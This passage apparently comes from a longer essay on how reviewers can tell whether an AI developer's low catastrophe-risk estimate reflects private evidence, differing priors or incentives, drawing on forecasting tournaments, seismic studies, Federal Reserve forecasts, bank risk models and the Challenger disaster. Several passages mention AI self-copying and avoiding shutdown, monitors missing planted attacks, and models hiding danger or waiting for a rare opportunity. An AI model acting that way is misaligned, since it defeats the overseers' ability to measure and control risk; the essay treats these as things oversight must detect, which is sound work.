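One of the best real cruxes, which did about equally well, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair of opponents by about 1.2 points. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

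The 5% depends heavily on measuring the gap in percentage points. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would narrow the gap by only about one point. In the invented example, a "yes" would widen the gap in points but reduce the ratio of the odds from about 210 to 49. A "no" would narrow the gap in points but raise the ratio to about 410. In a review of small risks, a crux that scores badly when measured in points might therefore still be worth asking about.

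### What the experiment implies about priors

Most of this disagreement was about things the participants did not expect to learn by 2030. The institute also found moderate evidence that the two groups had engaged with and understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The remaining disagreement seemed to come from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did to many large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

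Timing explained some of the gap. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. When the risk covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms as well as extinction or collapse, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Two people who seem to have different priors about how dangerous AI is may therefore differ about when they expect its largest effects.

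Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary challenged its interpretation. One objected that the concerned group's preference for theoretical arguments was a difference in worldview only if the group reasoned that way about other subjects too. If it did so only for AI, it might be making an exception for an idea it was attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, however they usually reason. A third pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views had left out the group's leading claim, that survival requires many things to go right. That omission casts some doubt on how well the groups understood each other.

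One reader argued that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to outweigh the poor track record of long arguments about the future. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in believing their work is vital. This is reasonable evidence against the 20% figure, but skill at forecasting events a few years ahead may not carry over to catastrophes decades away.

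The experiment is only a partial guide to a risk review. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their lack of agreement is less surprising than it would be in a random group. Also, no one was withholding confidential test results. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds where theory had not, and a developer's private files may contain that kind of evidence. Asking each party to condition on the other's test results could therefore close more of a gap than eight weeks of argument did.

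### Two earthquake studies of the same nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the eastern and central United States and got very different answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The NRC also recommended that the industry do its own, and a group of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The studies had 56 plants in common. As in the example of the developer and the reviewer, the industry's study gave the lower estimate of risk.

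Both studies relied on expert judgement, because large earthquakes are rare in the region. But according to the NRC, they questioned their experts in different ways, though at the time there was little sign that this would matter. Livermore sent individual experts written questionnaires and the data they asked for, but didn't hold workshops or encourage them to discuss their answers. EPRI gave all its experts the same database, put them in teams that each included a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and held workshops on the competing theories.

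Much of the gap between Livermore's and EPRI's estimates came from one of Livermore's five experts on ground motion (how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake). The US Department of Energy's *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration* compares the two studies' median estimates of the chance of shaking above 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. At the typical plant, Livermore's estimate was 1.67 times EPRI's with that expert included and 1.06 times EPRI's without.

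An outlier affects a mean more than a median. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) found that the Livermore and EPRI studies differed much more in their means than in their medians.

Another important cause was how Livermore had worded a question to its experts. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with the equation log N = a − bm, where N is the number of earthquakes and m is the magnitude. Livermore had asked its experts how uncertain they were about a and about b, without accounting for the connection between them. The equation has to fit the smaller earthquakes that instruments have recorded, so if b is lower than expected, a must be lower too.

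For example, suppose the best estimates are a = 4 and b = 1, which predict one earthquake of magnitude 4 a year and one of magnitude 6 every hundred years. Someone who treats the two errors as unrelated might combine a high a of 4.5 with a low b of 0.9, which would make magnitude 6 earthquakes about 13 times as frequent. But those values also predict about eight earthquakes of magnitude 4 a year, which contradicts the records. Matching the records at magnitude 4 with a b of 0.9 requires an a of 3.6, which makes magnitude 6 earthquakes only 1.6 times as frequent as the best estimates predict.

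Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. It interviewed the earthquake-frequency experts individually, showed them curves based on the historical record, and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, reported that these experts' preferred values hardly changed but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. Their new answers and new ground-motion estimates together cut Livermore's mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30. The new answers alone cut it by a factor of 5.

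The regulator's higher figure therefore came partly from how its contractor questioned people. An AI reviewer who compared only final figures could easily mistake this kind of problem for a difference in priors or for industry bias. Comparing intermediate estimates, such as how often each side expects a dangerous model to pass, gives the reviewer a much better chance of finding it.

Nobody fully explained the gap, however. Livermore's means were still higher than EPRI's in the range that matters most for reactor safety. The sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose original task, according to a National Academies review, was to reconcile the two studies. The committee instead chose to design a better method for future studies. Its members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that the differences were due to procedure rather than technical matters, but said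 they had not tried to identify past errors individually.

### Making experts examine each other's data

The committee's method, the SSHAC process, separates roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for a particular theory, an evaluator weighs all the theories and data, and an integrator combines them into a weighted range of estimates. In a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled with the roles so that everyone knew which role a speaker was playing.

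The process has four levels of increasing complexity and cost. At the top two, the organisers build a database for all the experts and hold at least three workshops, where the experts question each other's data and models. A review panel follows the work from the start and reports after each workshop. The evaluators must represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations, including those they reject, and be able to explain every weight they assign, but they don't have to reach a consensus.

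This goes further than asking an expert for a figure conditional on someone else's evidence, because the expert has to understand that evidence well enough to defend its place in the final estimate. An AI review could adapt the idea by having a member of the developer's staff present the reviewer's case to the group, and the reviewer present the developer's. If either side doesn't recognise its own case in the other's presentation, the two sides aren't ready to give conditional figures.

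The integrator can also give less weight to an extreme view if its proponent fails to support it under questioning, rather than automatically weighting every expert equally. The NRC cautions that this doesn't permit anyone to exclude a view because they dislike the result. That limit is particularly important in AI, where the only person to report an alarming result may also be the only one who ran the right test.

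US nuclear plants used level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to the NRC. But the process is slow. A study of volcanic hazards at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years, and later studies there took about a year each, with panels of only four or five experts. A developer may replace its model before such a study is finished. The process also produces one combined estimate and doesn't necessarily show why two organisations disagreed, so a reviewer who uses it should still record each side's figures before and after the workshops.

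### How the answers can go wrong

Cross-conditioning requires people to report what they would think if they knew less, and people are bad at this. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. When the volunteers who had been told were asked what they would have predicted without knowing the outcome, they gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't been told.

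A developer that has spent months looking at clean results may similarly forget how worried it was beforehand. If it would have said 2% before the tests but now remembers 0.5%, the 20-fold gap between its current estimate and the reviewer's would seem to combine a factor of 4 from priors with a factor of 5 from the evidence, when all of it came from the evidence. The best protection is a dated estimate from before the tests. If there isn't one, colleagues who know the model's public record but haven't seen the results can estimate the risk instead.

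People may also fail to follow their conditional answers. A reviewer who promised to move to 0.41% after a clean result may see one and move only to 1.5%. This can be justified, for example if the tests turn out to be easier than their description suggested. The reviewer should then name the missing detail and say what figure they would have promised had they known it. If no such detail exists, either the promise or the new figure is wrong, and the reviewer should publish both.

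The participants in the 2023 collaboration will face this test publicly, because their conditional forecasts are on record and most of their questions have answers due by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which suggests that the participants expected some inconsistency or social influence.

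A party can also keep its final figure where it wants by changing its prior after seeing the evidence. A reviewer who accepts that the developer's tests have a ratio of 5, but doesn't want to go below 2%, can decide that its prior was really 9.3%. A developer can do the same in the other direction. If an audit discredits the developer's tests, its figure should return to 0.99%, but the developer may say 0.2% and explain that its experience with earlier models was always reassuring.

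New arguments can justify changing either side's prior. But a side that revises its prior after seeing the results should show the old and new figures together and give a reason that would have applied whatever the results were. The developer already had its experience with earlier models before the tests, so it has to explain why that experience didn't count towards the 0.99%.

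## Using short-term forecasts to test who knows more

Nobody can settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 2% just by waiting. If the developer's figure were right, it would take about 185 independent years of running such models for the record to favour it by a factor of 20. If the reviewer's figure were right, it would take about 73 years for the record to favour it as strongly, and one or two of those years would include a catastrophe.

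The developer and the reviewer can also forecast smaller events that will happen soon, such as the model's score in its next hacking evaluation, the number of serious incidents next month, or how many of 50 planted attacks the company's monitors will miss. They can then score these forecasts against what happened, which isn't possible for the hypothetical figures used in cross-conditioning. If the developer's private evidence is informative, the developer should forecast better than the reviewer.

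Both sides should write down their forecasts before either sees the result. A third party should judge the outcomes, because a developer can reduce its incident count by redefining "incident".

### How many questions the comparison needs

Suppose the developer gives a probability of 80% on each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and the reviewer gives 60%. A "yes" is 80/60, or 1.33, times as probable if the developer's figure is right. A "no" is 20/40, or half, as probable. The ratios for independent questions multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are 0.288 for a "yes" and −0.693 for a "no". If the developer's 80% is right, the average question contributes

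0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.09

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching a ratio of 20 in the developer's favour takes about 33 questions on average. Because of luck, the developer has only an even chance of having reached 20 after 33 questions, and the reviewer has an 11% chance of being ahead. A 90% chance of reaching 20 takes about 85 questions.

| Developer's forecast (correct) | Reviewer's forecast | Average log likelihood ratio per question | Questions for a ratio of 20 |
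|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.33 | 9 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.09 | 33 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.03 | 116 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02 | 185 |

When two sides' forecasts are half as far apart, it takes about four times as many questions to tell which side forecasts better, so questions on which they nearly agree are hardly worth asking. A recent contest between people and AI systems had this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. This gap was so small compared with the variation between questions that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, when the professionals led by 20 points per question, their advantage was statistically significant.

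The questions also have to be independent. If 33 questions come in groups of three that always turn out the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 11 independent questions. Outcomes for a single model are especially likely to share a cause, such as an unexpectedly good training run, so a reviewer should spread the questions over several models and kinds of event.

The calculation also assumes that one side is right. If the events happen 70% of the time, the average question moves the log ratio by less than 0.01, and neither side builds a lasting lead. The best forecast would then be a mixture of the two sides' forecasts.

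### Forecast-encompassing tests

Economists have a test that finds the best mixture. They collect many cases in which both sides made a forecast, and fit the equation

outcome = a + b × developer's forecast + c × reviewer's forecast + error

If b is positive and c is zero, the developer's forecast "encompasses" the reviewer's, meaning that the reviewer's forecast adds no useful information to the developer's. If both are positive, each side knows something the other doesn't. The test needs forecasts that vary from case to case, and it works poorly if the two sides' forecasts rise and fall together, because the equation then can't separate b from c.

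A simpler version explains the reviewer's errors by the gap between the forecasts:

outcome − reviewer's forecast = a + b × (developer's forecast − reviewer's forecast) + error

Suppose the reviewer expects the monitors to miss 20 planted attacks and the developer expects them to miss 10. If past cases gave a = 0, the best forecast is 10 when b = 1, 15 when b = 0.5, and 20 when b = 0.

The constant a captures any steady error. If a developer's forecasts are always five attacks too low but correctly predict which months will be worse, then a = 5 and b = 1. The reviewer should then use the developer's forecast and add five. A company can therefore be both optimistic and well informed, and comparing only average errors could hide how well informed it is.

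### What the Federal Reserve knew

US Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation before each policy committee meeting, and the Fed keeps the forecasts confidential for five years. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) used an encompassing test to show that the Fed knew considerably more about future inflation than commercial forecasters did.

The 1996 working-paper version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared Fed forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with those of a forecasting company and two surveys of professional forecasters. For quarters after the current one, b was usually between 1 and 1.5, so anyone who had both forecasts should have given the commercial one no weight. The result held up when Romer and Romer left out the early 1980s, when the Fed had correctly expected a sharp fall in inflation and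 the commercial forecasters hadn't. It also held up when they put the Fed at a disadvantage by using its forecast from the previous month.

Romer and Romer concluded that the Fed most likely forecast better because its staff were better at interpreting information, with far more resources than any commercial forecaster. Secret data probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the Fed received official statistics at most a few days before the public, yet its forecasts were better many quarters ahead. The Fed's knowledge of its own plans for interest rates doesn't seem to explain it either, because rate changes take three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the Fed's forecasts were already better at one or two quarters.

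Winning a forecasting contest doesn't prove that a developer holds private evidence. To check, the reviewer could read the developer's files and then repeat the contest with new questions. If the developer's advantage disappears, it came from the evidence in the files. If the advantage remains, the developer is better at interpreting the evidence or knows about its own plans. For example, a developer about to install a new filter can predict a fall in incidents without knowing any more than the reviewer does about how dangerous the model is.

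A forecasting advantage can also fade. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that from 1992 to 2001 the Fed was more accurate only in forecasting inflation over a very short horizon. AI companies change their models and monitoring much faster than the economy changes, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on the results of one contest for long.

### How disagreement changes with the horizon

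Comparing how much forecasters disagree at short and long horizons can help separate private evidence from priors, even before anyone knows the outcomes. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, reasoned that private information about today's economy matters most for forecasts of the near future. Growth and inflation tend to return to their long-run averages, so the same information does little to improve forecasts two years ahead. Forecasters who still disagree that far ahead must have different beliefs about the averages.

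The data are monthly forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, by an average of 26 forecasters. Each forecaster predicted the same calendar year repeatedly, from 24 months before the year ended to one month before. The table gives the typical spread between forecasters, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
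|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Patton and Timmermann then built a model in which each forecaster sees a slightly different signal about the economy and makes the best forecast from it, before moving that forecast towards a personal belief about the long-run average. The less reliable the signal, the further the forecast moves. The researchers adjusted the model until the spread of its simulated forecasts at each horizon, and the errors in those forecasts, matched the real ones as closely as possible.

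Removing the differences between forecasters' signals hardly changed the model's fit, but removing the differences in their long-run beliefs made the fit for growth much worse at all but the shortest horizons. Forecasters also tended to stay at the same end of the range. In forecasts made more than a year ahead, those in the most optimistic third on growth had a 66% chance of being there again the next year, compared with 33% by chance.

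The evidence is weaker for inflation, where the model failed a test of overall fit and didn't account for how much forecasters disagreed in the last few months. "Priors" here also includes different statistical models of the long run, because 18 years of data were too few to separate the effects of priors and models.

An AI reviewer could ask both sides to forecast the same quantity one, six and 24 months ahead. If their forecasts differ a lot for next month's evaluation but hardly at all for the longer run, private evidence is the more likely cause. If they agree about next month but differ increasingly after that, different priors are more likely.

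AI capabilities don't revert to an average as inflation does, though, and this can mislead the reviewer. Suppose unpublished training results convince the developer that a capability doubles every four months, while the reviewer, going by public models, thinks it doubles every six. Their forecasts for four months ahead differ by a factor of about 1.3, and their forecasts for 24 months ahead differ by a factor of 4. The gap grows with the horizon even though private evidence caused all of it. The method is therefore less reliable for capabilities than for quantities with a stable level, such as the share of planted attacks that monitors miss.

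### How forecasts of AI have scored

In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

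| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes largely reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single question, they favour the experts by a factor of about 3, compared with about 65 if they were independent. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A reviewer who compares forecasts with the developer should score both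 rules too, since a side that can't beat them hasn't shown that it has special knowledge.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had not expected AI to solve an open problem of that kind until about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

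Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the expert panel, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

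Some forecasts were close, and others predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on four of five benchmarks and 20 points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress, and later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts two predictions by company leaders as misses. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

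Company leaders see unreleased models, which might explain why they predicted the overall pace of progress better. But Todd attributes many of the errors in his own early forecasts to choosing a midpoint between an old trend and a faster one that was already visible in public data. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and became more accurate without any private evidence. The leaders may simply have believed the faster trend sooner. Their success also does little to support a low risk estimate, because predicting how quickly models gain abilities doesn't show that someone can judge whether the models are safe.

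### Whether near-term skill carries over to catastrophes

The main objection to these contests is that skill at forecasting near events may not extend to rare disasters. The 2022 tournament gives this some support, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. That is a reason not to defer to the sceptics in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration just because most of them were superforecasters. Forecasts may also be less reliable on some high-stakes questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

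One reply is that the tournament's questions had little to do with the causes of catastrophe. Knowing the future price of green hydrogen doesn't help estimate the danger from a language model. A reviewer can instead ask about the steps in the developer's argument, where a wrong forecast would directly change the risk estimate. If the developer expects its monitors to catch 90% of planted attacks and they catch half, its estimate has to rise, whether or not forecasting skill carries over to other questions.

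Some questions distinguish the two sides' forecasts with far fewer tests than others. Suppose both sides think a dangerous model would pass the next safety tests 80% of the time. The reviewer's 2% estimate then implies a 99.6% chance of a clean result, and the developer's 0.1% implies 99.98%. It would take more than 900 unrelated models to tell those forecasts apart. But if the developer thinks a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time and the reviewer thinks 80%, they can forecast the results of tests on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. About three such models, trained in different ways, would be enough to make the results 20 times as likely under one side's forecast as under the other's.

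A model that became dangerous by accident may hide it better than one that researchers made dangerous on purpose, and a model that waits for a rare opportunity may cause no smaller incidents to forecast. The developer could therefore forecast every monitor result and test score better than the reviewer and still be wrong about such a model.

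## Testing whether an estimate follows the estimator's incentives

A developer may forecast monitor results accurately, knowing that someone will score those forecasts, and still give too low an estimate of catastrophe risk, which nobody can score. A reviewer can test for this by checking whether risk estimates vary with what the estimator stands to gain. A model is equally dangerous whoever profits from it, so the people who benefit most from a low estimate shouldn't consistently have more reassuring private evidence or honest priors.

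The test needs several estimators who assess the same thing but have different stakes in the answer:

log odds of the estimate = risk of the thing assessed + estimator's usual strictness + b × stake + error

If b is zero, the stake makes no difference, and if b is negative, estimates fall as the stake rises. With a stake of 1 for the developer and 0 for the reviewer, b = −3 would account for the whole gap between 0.1% and 2%, because the estimates differ by a factor of 20 and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

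But people with different stakes usually differ in other ways too. Those with the most to gain often know the most, and people who think a technology is safe are more willing to work on it. A good comparison therefore varies the stake while holding knowledge and temperament as constant as possible. The best examples come from banking.

### Banks that rated the same borrowers

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that bad loans don't bankrupt them. Under the Basel II rules, which an international committee of bank supervisors proposed in 2004, a large bank can make its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate reduces the capital it needs, so the bank has an incentive to estimate low, much as an AI developer does when rating its own model.

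*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared fifteen banks' risk estimates for loans they shared with one another, covering 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the banks sharing that loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

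Banks that were short of capital, and so had the most to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. When a bank's capital ratio (its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Across loan portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by a third. The way the ratio is calculated can't explain this pattern, because low default estimates make a bank's capital ratio look higher.

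Knowing a borrower better than other lenders do does not easily explain why weakly capitalised banks gave lower estimates. Better knowledge should sometimes raise an estimate, and there is no obvious reason why it should be more reassuring at banks that lack capital. Plosser and Santos also checked the interest rates on loans that eight of the banks had arranged. A bank with reassuring private knowledge would charge a rate in line with its low estimate. The weakly capitalised banks charged more for each unit of risk they reported, and their estimates explained less of the variation in their rates. They apparently set rates using information that they left out of the estimates they gave regulators.

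When a bank's capital ratio fell over time, its risk estimates also fell relative to other banks'. This makes it less likely that the link merely reflects temperament, with risk-tolerant banks both holding little capital and sincerely seeing less danger. The link was also at least as strong among banks that had just arranged the loan themselves, which have less freedom to choose their borrowers. That counts against the explanation that weakly capitalised banks are choosier and lend only to borrowers they think well of. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same main findings.

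Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates may be unrelated to their incentives. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large US banks gave very different default probabilities for loans they shared, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. A single low estimate is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### German loans before and after the estimates counted

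Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other but not with what borrowers went on to do. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had data on both. German banks began using their own default estimates to set capital in 2007. Supervisors had to approve the models first, so 45 banks moved their loans to the new system gradually, one portfolio at a time. For several years, a company could have a loan from one bank where the bank's estimate determined capital and a loan from another bank where it didn't yet.

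Both banks estimated the probability that the same company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year, so it doesn't come from some banks being more optimistic than others.

Actual defaults are the most direct answer to the objection about better knowledge. Where estimates determined capital, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year. Where estimates did not yet determine capital, they averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of borrowers defaulted each year. If the lower estimates had come from favorable private information, fewer of those borrowers should have defaulted.

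The models that determined capital were slightly better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, so poor models don't explain the low figures either. An AI developer could similarly know more about its model than anyone else and still give an estimate that is too low.

The banks underestimated default rates most where doing so reduced their required capital most. Under the capital formula, a small reduction in the estimate has the largest effect when the estimate is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Some of this gap would arise without any incentive, because the lowest estimates include those that are low by accident. But accidental errors should also have made the highest estimates too high, and those were too low by a factor of 1.2. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual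 default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Regulators also need to know whether a bank reports low risk because its loans are safe or because its model understates risk. They can find out by giving many banks the same portfolio to assess, since any differences in the answers must then come from how the banks model risk. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) did this with 15 international banks, using hypothetical trading portfolios so that no bank could have inside knowledge of them.

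For loans, the Basel Committee had 32 banks estimate the risk of the same real borrowers. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reported that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. Their different estimates could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%. A wider comparison of more than 100 banks showed that most of the variation in their average risk came from real differences in what they held.

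Banks may well know some of these borrowers better than others, but that probably wasn't the main source of disagreement. The banks agreed most closely about companies and least about governments, although a bank is more likely to have private knowledge of a company it lends to than of a government. The committee suggested another possible cause: borrowers of this kind seldom default, so there is little data on them. Estimates of AI catastrophe also have little data to draw on.

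The European Banking Authority (EBA) now runs such exercises every year. Its latest review of internal models for trading risk covered 43 banks, and supervisors considered most of the deviations justified (EBA, 2026). An unusual figure is a reason to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank may have a good one.

The same bank can also produce different figures for different purposes. EBA (2026) compared the loan default probabilities that banks calculated for their accounts with those they calculated for capital rules. The typical accounting figure was between 60% and 90% of the regulatory one, depending on the type of loan. The capital rules include minimum values and safety margins that the accounting rules lack, so the gap doesn't show that banks exaggerate risk to their regulators. A reviewer who compares the figures a developer gives to different audiences likewise has to make sure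 first that they use the same definitions.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

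Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Estimator | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 to 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The four estimates fall roughly in order of how much each party stood to lose from a bad estimate. Four estimates would fall in a given order by chance only one time in 24, but anyone who has already seen them can easily rank the stakes to fit, so the match is only suggestive.

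The case against private evidence is stronger. The Marshall engineers reported to management, so management had no separate source of test results. Its own records showed perhaps 16 serious engine failures in about 250,000 seconds of running. Feynman assumed at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, the equivalent of about 500 missions, and so estimated the chance of failure from unknown problems alone at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. For the solid-fuel boosters, the launch range's safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

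The Shuttle's flight record couldn't have supplied the missing evidence. If one flight in 100 ends in disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row, the record before Challenger's last flight, is 79%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it is almost 100%, so the record was only 1.27 times as likely under management's figure. Some flights had also come back with hot gas damage to the rubber seals in the boosters, which were not designed to erode. Officials noted that the damage went only a third of the way to the point of failure and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

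NASA officials also justified their low failure estimate by arguing that, because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes NASA's later reconstruction of the risk, which found little improvement over the first 25 flights. According to a news report on collectSPACE, a space history site, the study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, about ten times the engineers' figure. But 24 successes followed by a loss are about equally probable under both estimates, so the flight record alone doesn't show which is right. A reviewer who finds that a developer's estimate follows the developer's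 incentives still shouldn't assume that the party with the least at stake has the correct number.

### A proposal for AI developers

Similar tests could be run by reviewers of AI risk. The ones described here are proposals, with invented numbers.

The closest equivalent to the shared loans would be for developers' risk teams to rate both their own models and their rivals'. Each team would receive a dossier on every model, with the same headings and level of detail. Suppose two developers gave these figures.

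| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's team | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Developer B's team | 2% | 0.25% |

Multiplying the two figures for rivals' models and dividing by the two for the teams' own gives (0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.25 × 0.25), or 16. The square root is 4, so on average each team rates its own model's risk four times lower than it would rate that of an equally dangerous rival model. The calculation cancels out real differences between the models and any general difference in strictness between the teams. The teams could gain from either underrating their own risk or overrating their competitors', and the calculation can't show which they did. Academics with no stake could rate the same dossiers to separate the two.

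A team can't forget what it knows about its own model, so it should give one figure based only on the dossier and another based on everything it knows. If private evidence explains the favourable ratings, the second figure should be higher than the first for some models. The comparison needs to include models the company never released, because companies will tend to release the ones with good private results. Rivals would be reluctant to exchange dossiers on their newest models, so a first trial could use older ones.

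A reviewer could also compare internal drafts with the published report, counting the edits that made a claim more reassuring and those that made it less so. METR did something similar when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and listed how its own review changed between them. If edits were equally likely to go either way, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 were reassuring would be only 2%. But the draft might have been deliberately cautious, so the reviewer should ask who requested each change and what evidence prompted it. Dropping a doubt that staff still hold, as in the public wording of Anthropic's August 2026 report, is stronger evidence that incentives shaped the estimate than correcting an error is.

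The reviewer would also collect dated estimates and check whether they fell when the company set a release date, using estimates for shelved models as a comparison. Another sign of incentives could be estimates that cluster just below a threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards. If ten estimates fell close to the threshold and each was equally likely to land on either side, the chance of nine or more landing below it would be about 1%. A developer may have an honest reason for such a cluster, such as stopping training early or adding safeguards to stay below the threshold.

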